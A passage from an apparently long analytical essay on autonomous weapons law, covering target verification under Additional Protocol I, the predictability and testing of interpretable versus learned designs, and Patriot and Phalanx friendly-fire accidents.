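One missing requirement is that people approve of what they foresee. Anyone who lays a mine can predict that it will injure whoever steps on it. The pressure plate responds the same way to a soldier, a farmer and a child, and understanding the mine perfectly only confirms that it cannot tell them apart. The domain also needs to be limited in time as well as place, because a mine stays where it is for decades, during which the army leaves, the war ends and people return to their fields.

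Three comparisons with similar weapons help to show which of these faults matters most.

States first tried to correct the faults without a ban. In 1996 they amended the mines protocol to the Geneva convention on conventional weapons. Anti-personnel mines remained lawful in areas that an army marks, monitors and fences to keep civilians out. Elsewhere, mines had to self-destruct, 90 percent of them within 30 days, with a backup that would leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. These rules limit the domain in place and time, much as the exemption argument would require. Most governments still chose a ban the following year. Many doubted that armies would follow such rules in war. That is a reason to distrust written limits, but it does not show that limits would be inadequate if they were kept.

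A fenced minefield has another fault, even if every civilian stays out and every mine switches itself off on time. Like a heat sensor, a mine cannot tell an attacker from someone who is wounded or surrendering. Changing the fence or the timer would not help. The mine would need to recognise who is still fighting, or a person would have to decide when it explodes.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that the victim sets off, but not charges that a soldier detonates on command. Both can kill the same people in the same place, but the soldier can see who is there and decide not to detonate the charge. For weapons aimed at people, then, most governments have accepted that human judgement at the moment of attack makes a decisive difference.

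The treaty also leaves out mines designed for vehicles, which are about as simple and can last as long. These mines can destroy buses and aid trucks as well as military vehicles, because the pressure plate responds only to weight. So a target profile that describes objects is not enough to justify an exemption, which must also depend on which objects in the area can match that profile.

### Which conditions are necessary

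The example of the mine suggests some conditions for saying that people exercised their judgement in advance. One is that everything in the domain that matches the target profile should be a lawful target. With most weapons, a person can correct for a profile that is slightly too broad, but nobody does this before each attack by an autonomous weapon, so any innocent object that fits the profile is at risk. The ICRC (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. This would meet much of the condition, but it would not by itself protect a friendly jet, which is also military by nature.

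This condition also rules out targeting people, even without an argument about dignity, because no sensor reading reliably shows that a soldier has not surrendered. Crewed vehicles are a less clear case because their crews can surrender too.

The surroundings must be free of civilians, or the possible harm to them must be small enough for someone to weigh beforehand. A narrow target does not guarantee this. Some tanks carry launchers that detect an incoming rocket and shoot it down a fraction of a second before it hits. The target is very narrow, but the tank may be in a crowded street, where fragments can hit people nearby. The crew would have to consider those people when deciding whether to leave the launcher on.

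The weapon must also stop before circumstances change too much. A person supervising it could switch it off, or it could shut itself down soon enough that little could have changed. Either safeguard can be enough, so constant supervision is not strictly necessary. A weapon that searches for hours without a radio link has neither, unless it operates where little can change in that time.

Finally, an identifiable person must have decided that these conditions hold at the time and place of the attack. Otherwise, nobody has judged that particular attack, because the engineers only judged targets in general.

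Four weapons meet these conditions to different degrees. The table assumes that an officer has made the decision in each case.

| Weapon and place | Is everything that matches a lawful target? | Are civilians safe? | Does it stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles in mid-ocean | Nearly, but a friendly jet might match | Yes, as far as the crew can tell | Yes, the crew can switch it off |
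| Fenced minefield with self-destructing mines | No, a surrendering soldier can set off a mine | Yes, if the fence holds | Mostly, after about a month |
| Radar-hunting drone over a valley with a village | Yes, if its library holds only enemy military signals | No, a radar may stand beside the school | Perhaps, after two hours |
| Tank's rocket defence in a crowded street | Yes, if it recognises rockets correctly | No, fragments may hit people nearby | Yes, the crew can switch it off |

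These conditions do not include an interpretable design, and the example of the mine shows that such a design is not sufficient. It still helps people check that the target profile matches only what they intend. Thorough testing might show the same for a design that nobody can understand, though this is disputed.

Together, the conditions seem to satisfy those whose reason for wanting human judgement is that circumstances vary. They would not satisfy Heyns if the target has people in it, so an exemption acceptable to nearly everyone would be limited to uncrewed targets. The conditions also do not prevent every accident, but if the ship's gun destroys a friendly jet, the officers should be able to explain why they thought its settings were safe.

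The conditions depend on where and when a weapon is used as well as on its design, so states could sensibly exempt only particular uses of a weapon, not the model itself. With the same settings, Phalanx meets the conditions in mid-ocean but not in a harbour under an airport's approach path.

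## Can the judgement be made before the weapon is switched on?

American policy and the proposal to exempt narrow systems both depend on people making their judgement before the weapon is activated. An officer studies the area, decides that the weapon may operate there and activates it, and that decision has to cover whatever the weapon then attacks. But at activation, nobody has yet found the object that the weapon will hit. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can comply that early with the rule in international humanitarian law on checking targets before an attack.

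### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires planners and commanders to check, as far as feasible, that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The British military manual applies this duty to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

The duty concerns the particular object under attack. As Sari points out, an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Judges have taken the same approach. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, defended attacks by citing the character of the zones where they took place, but the appeals judges rejected this and looked at who the targets were in specific incidents.

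An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain thought this unrealistic, and states agreed to require only what is feasible. They still disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed level can be right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do.

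The duty also continues until the attack. The British manual tells planners to keep reviewing their target lists, because an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved. Under Norway's manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack must identify that person again.

### The Red Cross answer

The ICRC holds that before people activate an autonomous weapon, they must judge whether each strike it could make would be lawful. It reasons that only people may make this judgement, and that the weapon by definition attacks without human intervention once it is active. To fit this requirement into the rules on attack, the ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, even if the weapon strikes hours later. It cites the 1996 mines protocol, which applies several of these rules from the moment someone lays a mine.

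Boulanin and colleagues note that an attack might instead begin when the weapon starts to search its area, or when it picks out an object. The United States said in 2019 that activating a weapon might not be an attack. If the attack begins with the search, and a drone has to fly for an hour before searching, the commander might have to make the assessment when the drone arrives, using newer information. But the commander could act on that information only if the drone was still in radio contact.

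The ICRC also says that attackers must collect information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone. This seems to conflict with finishing the assessment at activation. The two are compatible only if people approve every possible strike beforehand and then supervise the weapon so they can stop it if circumstances change. The ICRC does ask for such supervision. It adds that a commander may not excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene, if another available weapon would have left time.

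### Sari's argument that activation is too early

Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the thing described is a military objective that the law allows someone to attack.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other three parts were about.

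*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) similarly divides the use of targeting software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location.

In planned NATO operations, different people do the four parts over days or weeks. For example, analysts compile a file on an ammunition depot, others check the sources, and officers and lawyers then confirm that the depot is a lawful target. They have approved only a description in a file, so before attacking, the crew must establish that the building in front of them is the depot described. NATO calls this positive identification. Sari argues that no one has fully verified the target until the crew has done this.

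An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon has approved a category of target, such as hostile radars. There is no particular radar to identify yet, so nobody can do the fourth part. Sari concludes that verification remains unfinished until the weapon finds an object, and that the weapon then has to finish it. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which the Lieber Institute published six days before the Geneva group's last session, is a short version of the argument.

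A defender of early judgement could reply that the law requires only what is feasible, so a commander who did everything possible before launch would have complied even though nobody had identified the individual radar. But identifying it may have become impossible only because the commander chose this weapon. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the law requires people to take part in verifying the target if they could do so with more confidence than the machine.

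A commander can also verify every candidate target beforehand. If an island has only three radars and the commander has checked all three, it hardly matters which one the weapon hits. Sari could answer that the commander has then chosen a specific group of targets, so the weapon is not autonomous in the Geneva chair's sense. This makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition, since a weapon counts as autonomous only if nobody has picked out its individual targets. Many real cases fall between three known radars and any radar in a province. The fewer objects the weapon could encounter, the closer an advance check comes to full verification.

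### Who does what in two weapons

Sari compares one weapon modelled on the Harpy with another modelled on the SPICE-250. In the second case, the operator sends the bomb to search for air-defence launchers and artillery without assigning it a target.

| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply a library of hostile signals, and the weapon detects emissions | People supply target profiles, and the weapon scans the area for candidates |
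| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence required, and the weapon tests each match | People set the confidence required, and the weapon classifies each candidate by features it has learned |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, when it matches an emission | The weapon, when it chooses a vehicle, tracks it and confirms the match |

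The Harpy has the easier task. A radar is a target because it emits the hostile signal, so when the Harpy matches that signal correctly, it directly applies the lawyers' conclusion. It also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it has little time to lose the target or confuse it with something else.

The SPICE-250's choice of target is only as reliable as the link between the visual features it has learned and the facts that matter legally. The bomb also has to follow the same vehicle from detection to impact. If a launcher drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side, the bomb must detect that this is a different vehicle.

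When the weapon finds several launchers, it ranks them using criteria that people have set. Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A program that ranked launchers only by military value would ignore the danger to civilians. People could not make that comparison themselves when they switch the weapon on, because they would not know where the launchers were.

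The maker says the SPICE-250's software learns its targets' characteristics before the strike. If the learning stops there, people can check the result. But Sari warns that if a weapon adjusted its own profiles or confidence levels, it would be hard to tell whether it was still applying a legal characterisation made by people or making a new one.

### Weighing harm to civilians

The rule of proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because the expected harm depends on where the target is. Sari argues that the rule does not apply until there is a specific target, so with an autonomous weapon it applies only after activation. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send what it has detected to a person who makes the assessment, though this slows the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but he thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to do this. Or its designers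 could program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. Avoiding every risk to civilian property would be even harder.

A commander who assumes the worst case may be able to judge more beforehand than Sari suggests. If destroying a radar would be proportionate at every spot in the search area where one could stand, the commander does not need to know which spot it will be. The ICRC's requirement to assess every possible strike is close to this approach. The approach is practical in an empty desert, but in a town the worst spot may be beside a school, and then the commander would have to rule out the whole search.

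### How an assessment ages

An assessment that was correct at activation may be wrong by the time the weapon strikes. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2021 that states had not yet taken detailed positions on how far in advance people may assess an attack or how long the assessment remains valid. The dominant view was that this depends on the surroundings, and that the assessment must be made closer to the strike when the area is more changeable or civilians are more likely to be there.

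A simple calculation shows how quickly this can matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real conflict. Suppose an officer has confirmed that an area contains no protected vehicles, such as ambulances or family cars, and that such vehicles then enter at random at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. The chance that at least one has entered after a given time is

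1 − e^(−rate × time)

The arrival rate multiplied by the length of the period is the average number of arrivals, and e raised to the negative of that number is the chance of no arrivals.

| Time since the officer's check | Chance that at least one protected vehicle has entered |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.7% |
| 30 minutes | 9.5% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 6 hours | 70% |

These are the chances that the officer's assumption has become false. The chance that the weapon hits someone is lower. If the weapon would attack one in ten of the arriving vehicles by mistake, the rate of mistaken attacks is 0.02 an hour, and the chance of at least one in six hours is about 11%. A more selective target profile would reduce that chance further, but it would not protect a family that parks beside a real target.

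A larger area has much the same effect as a longer search. If traffic is spread evenly, doubling the area doubles the rate of arrivals, and the chance of at least one in six hours rises from 70% to 91%. This is why proposals to limit a weapon's area and its operating time usually go together.

The time counts from when someone last looked at the area, which may be well before activation. If the officer relies on pictures that are two hours old when the weapon starts to search, there is already a 33% chance that a protected vehicle has entered. But someone who checks the area every five minutes and can stop the weapon never relies on an assessment more than five minutes old. Vehicles would enter just as often, but the person would have a chance to notice each one.

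Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. Refugees often travel in convoys, so arrivals may be rarer than the average suggests but involve many more people. Fighting can also drive civilians onto a road that was empty an hour earlier, so an officer who worked out the rate from a quiet week could badly underestimate the risk.

### Short defences and long searches

A ship's gun fires for only a few seconds, but its crew may have left it on automatic for much longer. If nobody has checked the surroundings for six hours, the crew's assessment is as old as that of an officer whose drone has been searching for that long. Normally the crew watches the radar picture and can switch the gun off when an airliner approaches, so the assessment stays recent.

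Both the ICRC's view and Sari's allow such a gun on the open sea. On the ICRC's view, the crew can anticipate every likely strike because few kinds of object will fly at the ship. On Sari's view, the gun completes the verification when it identifies a missile, and the duty to do everything feasible does not require a sailor to repeat the check if the missile would hit the ship before the sailor could finish. Because no person confirms the target, the gun's ability to recognise a missile matters a great deal on his account.

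The legal status of a radar-hunting drone's target changes slowly, since an enemy air-defence radar will very probably still be military after two and a half hours. The danger to people nearby can change much faster. At the illustrative rate, there is a 39% chance that a protected vehicle enters the area in that time. Because a bus emits no radar signals, the drone would not attack one, but it also would not detect one that had stopped beside the radar. It therefore could not assess the risk to the passengers or break off the attack to spare them. Unless someone is watching the area and can stop the drone, the commander should send it only where civilians are unlikely to come near a radar.

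The judgement is harder to make in advance for a weapon that searches for trucks, because both the target's status and its surroundings can change quickly. A truck may carry soldiers in the morning and a family in the afternoon. Even an excellent assessment at activation cannot determine which the weapon will hit. A person would have to check again shortly before the strike, or the weapon would have to tell the difference itself.

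### Whether a machine may ever make the legal assessment

The ICRC says that determining whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Sari replies that in every autonomous attack the machine does the last part of verification, so anyone who rejects all delegation must conclude that no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept this conclusion because they think officials must exercise discretion until the attack. But the ICRC would permit autonomous weapons against targets such as tanks and radars, so Sari thinks it should give up its absolute claim against delegation.

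The ICRC says machines may carry out technical tasks as long as people determine what is lawful. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the two, because a weapon that compares a signal with a profile is also assessing evidence, which is part of the legal duty. But the separation works fairly well for the Harpy. An officer can decide that any source of a certain signal in a certain area is a lawful target for the next two hours. The weapon then has to establish only whether such a source is present, because the officer has already decided that it would be a lawful target. The separation fails if the weapon has to weigh conflicting signs, such as a pickup truck with a covered load, armed men beside it and a white cloth tied to its door.

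Sari also points out that Article 57 is addressed to people but does not say what means they must use to verify a target. Another rule of the protocol presumes that a person or object is civilian in case of doubt, and some lawyers object that this rule requires a human mind because only people can doubt. Sari answers that a machine applies the rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low. This works when a vehicle is half hidden or the picture is blurred. But an army truck and an identical truck carrying a family may both match the profile perfectly, so low confidence would not stop the machine from firing at either.

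Governments have not settled whether the judgement can be made before the weapon is switched on. The June 2026 draft of the Geneva text called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean either that a person must be responsible for the assessment or that only a person may make it.

The difference between Sari's position and the ICRC's will matter more if machines improve. A future weapon might distinguish the family's truck from the army's as reliably as a soldier watching the road. Sari would let the weapon do all four parts of verification if the military benefit outweighed any likely harm to civilians and involving a person would slow the attack so much that the benefit disappeared. The ICRC would still require a person to determine that the strike was lawful.

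## Does understanding a design make its behaviour predictable?

An officer who judges an attack before activating the weapon has to know what the weapon will do afterwards. People can understand a design completely and still not know what the weapon will hit, but the case for exempting narrow systems rests on the assumption that a simple, interpretable design gives them this knowledge.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes between knowing how a weapon works, knowing how often it fails (its reliability), and knowing what will happen if it is activated in a particular place. The last is the kind of predictability that matters most to a commander. An anti-personnel mine can be reliable and fully understood, but the soldier who lays it cannot say who will step on it. The ICRC makes the same point about radar-hunting drones, whose operators do not know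 which radar a drone will hit.

People can also predict things they do not understand. A shepherd can predict what a trained dog will do without any theory of the dog's brain, as long as the field and the sheep are similar to those the dog is used to. Testing a weapon relies on the same idea, that its past behaviour shows what it will do in similar conditions.

### Designs that a reviewer can read

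The simplest interpretable design is a set of thresholds, like the limits that Phalanx operators set. In an invented example, a ship's gun fires at an object if it is approaching at between 200 and 1,000 metres a second, its path will pass within 100 metres of the ship, and it is outside every no-engage sector. A reviewer can tell from these rules, without a test, that an airliner landing at 75 metres a second cannot trigger the gun and that a friendly jet flying straight at the ship at 250 metres a second can.

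A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result, such as "attack" or "hold fire". With five yes-or-no questions on each path, a tree has at most 32 end points, and a reviewer can check them all. With 20 questions on each path, it can have more than a million. Each path is still easy to follow, but nobody will read them all, so a rule-based design is interpretable only while it stays small.

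To build a learned image classifier, developers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained network may contain millions of numbers and no written rule for classifying pictures. A reviewer can inspect the training pictures and measure the network's score on pictures that the developers held back, but cannot tell from reading the numbers how it will classify a new scene.

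A network can score highly in tests and still have a serious fault. If all the training pictures of missile launchers came from one exercise, where the launchers stood on bare earth, and all the pictures of lorries showed them on roads, the network could score perfectly by separating earth from tarmac. Testing it on pictures held back from the same exercise would not expose the fault, and the network would then classify a farmer's lorry in a field as a launcher.

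Developers can try to explain such a network after training it. One method colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Another fits a small, readable model to imitate the network, and a third looks for the smallest change to a picture that would reverse the result. In the lorry example, a coloured map that highlighted the ground would immediately alert a reviewer. But if it highlighted the vehicle's roof, the reviewer could not tell whether the network was responding to a launch tube or a ladder. The smaller model may also agree with the network on nearly every test picture but differ on an important one.

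| Design | What a reviewer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, rules or a small decision tree | Every combination of readings that leads to an attack | Which real objects will produce those readings |
| Learned image classifier | The training pictures and the score on test pictures | Which features it relies on, and how it will classify an unfamiliar scene |
| Learned classifier with explanations added afterwards | Roughly what influenced particular outputs | Whether the explanation is accurate, and whether it applies to other pictures |

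Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that investigators could use such methods to find which features of an input led to an incident. More speculatively, governments might use them to check whether other states are keeping to a treaty on AI. It is also uncertain, according to the review, how technical progress will lead to better governance. For weapons, the methods may well help investigators before they help the officials who approve a design, because an investigator has one known failure to explain, while an official has to anticipate failures that nobody has seen.

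### What a proof can establish

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will behave correctly. In formal verification, they describe the program and a requirement mathematically and show that the program meets the requirement for every possible input. For the ship's gun, they might prove that the program never orders fire into a no-engage sector, whatever the radar readings, which no number of tests could establish.

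The proof covers the program and depends on assumptions about everything else. If the gun's mounting slips by two degrees, the gun may fire into the forbidden sector even though the proof is correct.

To prove that a system meets a requirement, someone also has to be able to write the requirement down precisely. "Never fire between bearings 40 and 60" is easy to write, but a program cannot meet the requirement "never fire at a friendly aircraft" if a friendly aircraft and a missile produce the same readings. Engineers can prove some limited properties of neural networks, for example that no slight change in brightness will alter how a network classifies one particular picture. The calculations become very demanding for large networks. Engineers cannot prove that a network will recognise every ambulance, because nobody can define an ambulance in terms of pixels.

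### What a test can establish

Tests cover the whole weapon, including the parts that a proof leaves out, but only for a limited number of trials. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)^n

A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a weapon does so, its testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, after a run of trials with no failures, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

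| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 or higher |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 or higher |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 or higher |
| 60,000 | About 1 in 20,000 or higher |

The figures hold only for conditions like those in the trials. Three thousand runs over a calm sea provide very little evidence of how the gun would perform in a harbour. The trials are also not independent if one aircraft flies past the gun 3,000 times on the same course, because they are then closer to a single trial.

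Few armed forces could afford 3,000 live firings, so testers supplement them with computer simulations. The ICRC warns that a simulation can include only the scenarios its makers thought of, and that checking its accuracy poses the same kind of problem. It adds that testers cannot know what share of a complex system's possible outputs they have tested.

War makes this worse because the enemy will try to change the conditions. The ICRC cites an experiment in which small stickers on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system for self-driving cars to classify it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy can also exploit a readable threshold, for example by attacking with something slower than 200 metres a second after learning that a gun ignores anything below that speed.

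### How situations multiply

Suppose testers want to try a weapon in every combination of circumstances, described by variables that can each take five values. If only speed, height, direction and weather matter, there are 625 combinations. Every further variable multiplies the total by five, so with ten variables there are nearly ten million. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

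For a weapon that attacks vehicles outside a town, ten variables is a low estimate. The testers would have to consider the type of vehicle, its load, its passengers, the light, the dust, the people nearby and anything that might partly hide the vehicle. Image networks have far more possible inputs. Even for a picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, the number of possible images has more than 3,000 digits.

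The technical argument for narrow systems is that a weapon engaging one kind of target in one kind of place has fewer variables to test. The ICRC says an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the air is a simpler environment than a street.

Testers don't need to try every combination, because many variables make no difference, and interpretability helps them work out which ones. If a gun's program uses only speed, path and sector, an aircraft's colour cannot change the result, so testers can leave it out. With an image network, they can't safely assume that anything in the picture is irrelevant.

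However, the program may ignore something that matters a great deal to whether an attack is right. Leaving a pilot's nationality out of the gun's program makes its output easier to predict but does not protect friendly pilots. Adding a sensor or a radio check might let the weapon spare more people, but it adds a part that can fail and more combinations to test. Designers of narrow weapons therefore have to leave out only the variables that do not matter, and which ones matter depends on where the weapon will operate.

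### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer classified incoming objects by programmed criteria, including their flight profile and whether they answered a radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, when it began its descent. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, queried it, got no reply and launched.

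A person made the final decision, so this was not an autonomous engagement. But the crew acted on a classification that came from fixed rules, and they had trained to trust it.

The inquiry found several causes:

- The criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles available all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
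- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

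The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The inquiry did not report that the classification program had malfunctioned. Someone who compared the missile criteria with the return procedures could probably have seen that a descending aircraft might meet the criteria if its identification signal failed. But one group knew the criteria and another planned the routes, and nobody knew about the fault in the Tornado. The accident resulted from a combination of parts that were each fairly easy to understand.

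On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. One of the two aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the other as a ballistic missile. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

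The Patriot did well against its intended targets. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

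Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, a rough figure because many of the flights never came near a battery. To show beforehand that the rate was lower, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure. A system that had passed 3,000 trials could still have had a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, enough to shoot down about 40 aircraft in that war.

The proportion of a system's alarms that are false depends on the mix of traffic as well as the system's error rate. In Iraq, a program that recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced 9 correct alarms and about 41 false ones, so roughly four alarms in five would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of 9, only about 4% of the alarms would have been wrong. The program and its error rates are the same in both cases, but a crew should trust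 its alarms much less in the first. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The coalition controlled the sky over Iraq, so any aircraft there was almost by definition American or British. Coyle thought that if the Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, its users needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. A commander could have taken into account who was flying, which no speed or height threshold did.

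The board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted identification system. That system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

### Accidents with Phalanx

Phalanx has also had accidents, which give reason to doubt the claim that a simple gun at sea is safe. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a British ship shot down an Iraqi missile while the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri, according to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a bulkhead, but nobody was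 hurt.

The Department of Defense called this a malfunction and gave no cause. If a part failed, the gun was unreliable and engineers would have to repair it. If the chaff met the gun's criteria, the gun worked as designed, but the crew had not foreseen what it would do near another ship's chaff. Officers would then have to change the settings or the rules for using automatic mode near other ships.

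Two later accidents happened during exercises in which an aircraft towed a practice target. In September 1994, a Taiwanese frigate's Phalanx, set to engage automatically, shot down a Learjet before it had passed the ship, killing all four people aboard. The captain had posted no lookout to confirm the aircraft's position, and the crew was not using the control panel that would have let him disengage the gun. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder. Both airmen ejected and survived. Early reports blamed a mechanical fault (Newdick, 2021, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). But *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who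 missed the mistake.

In both exercises the crews knew an aircraft would be ahead of the target, and they should have known the gun might lock on to it. The aircraft's safety depended on procedures about when to fire, which the crews did not follow. An interpretable gun would make those procedures easier to design but would not make crews follow them.

These accidents do not show that people would have done better. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified friendly Super Hornets in the Red Sea and decided to fire two missiles at them, hitting one and missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A Navy investigation found that the officer supervising the battle gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times'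 *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Whether to require explainability

The July 2026 Geneva draft would have required autonomous weapons to be explainable, but the adopted text does not include this requirement. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives a legal argument for it. The law of war does not regulate opaque AI directly, but without some understanding of a weapon, states will find it hard to review it, foresee its effects or investigate what went wrong. The paper concludes that using a fully opaque system could violate the law, and urges states to build in interpretability during development. It accepts that they will then have to balance transparency against performance.

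The same paper shows why this balance will be difficult. Armies most want autonomy where they lack a radio link, which is often in enemy-held cities they have not mapped well. Short written rules work poorly there, so designers turn to learned models, which handle variety better but are harder to understand. An army that insisted on designs that people can understand would therefore have to use its autonomous weapons mainly at sea, in the air and in other simple settings. People who favour an exemption only for narrow systems might welcome that restriction.

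The philosopher Nathan Wood is the main critic of the demand for explanation. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) warns against overvaluing explainability. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can control even an opaque weapon by setting limits and target parameters before they launch it. His example is a thermostat that uses machine learning to keep a room comfortable for its owner, who cannot follow how it reaches its settings. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. Wood says the thermostat is still under the owner's control, and the owner is at fault for not considering his colleague.

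This is a good argument about responsibility. A commander who launches an opaque weapon without thinking about who is in the area cannot blame the software. Limits on area and time also work even if no one understands the program, as long as a separate, reliable mechanism enforces them.

The comparison with a thermostat is weaker as an argument about prediction. A thermostat's owner knows roughly the worst it can do, which is to make the room as cold as the equipment allows. The worst an autonomous weapon can do within its limits depends on who is there. In a desert that contains only enemy tanks, it hardly matters how the weapon chooses between them. In a town, the limits still leave thousands of possible targets, and the commander must rely on the weapon's program to avoid the wrong ones. The need for an interpretable program therefore grows with the number of people and objects that the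 limits do not exclude.

Another objection to a strict requirement is that it could lead to more deaths. If an opaque system makes half as many mistakes as a readable one in good tests, it would be hard to justify the additional people the readable one kills by mistake. Supporters can answer that the comparison holds only in conditions like those tested, and that an army at war may not know when it has left those conditions. This answer is more convincing where conditions vary more, so it is strong for weapons used in a city and fairly weak for missiles over the ocean.

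Both sides also need to say whose understanding they mean. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators". *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, finds no clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand their systems, and says the commitment to such understanding is already under strain in Ukraine and Gaza. An operator with a minute to decide cannot study an explanation. The Patriot crew had a simple explanation, a symbol that wrongly indicated an anti-radiation missile. Engineers, legal reviewers and accident investigators have time to use a detailed explanation, so a requirement that systems be understandable would do more good if written mainly for them.

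### Two guns with the same test record

Imagine two ship's guns that have each passed the same 3,000 trials over open water. One follows a few thresholds and the other uses a neural network. As long as both are used only over open water, there is little reason to trust one more than the other.

Now the navy sends both ships to a strait with an airport beside it. An officer can compare the speeds and paths of the local airliners with the settings of the gun with thresholds, find any overlap and narrow the limits before the ship arrives. The change would need testing, but the officer would know what to test. The old trials of the gun with the network contain little evidence about airliners, and nobody can tell from its design whether it would fire at them, so the navy would have to run new trials or keep that gun in manual mode.

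If either gun shot down an airliner, investigators could replay the recorded readings through its program. If the gun used thresholds, they could find the setting that allowed the attack and correct it on every other ship. With the network, they could confirm the error and retrain, but they might not know whether the new training had fixed the cause or only that one case.

The officer in the strait still needs information that is not in either gun's design, such as which flights are due, whether an aircraft's identification signal has failed, and whether a pilot might turn towards the ship in an emergency. The officer can use readable settings to work out which of these facts to look for, but can learn the facts only by watching the strait.

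## How could the limits of a domain be defined and enforced?

Before the officer in the strait can decide whether to leave the gun on automatic, somebody has to define the conditions under which it may operate on its own. "Open water" is too vague. The crew needs to know how far from the coast open water begins, how to tell when the ship has left it, and what the gun should do then. Makers of self-driving cars have had to answer similar questions.

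### Operational design domains

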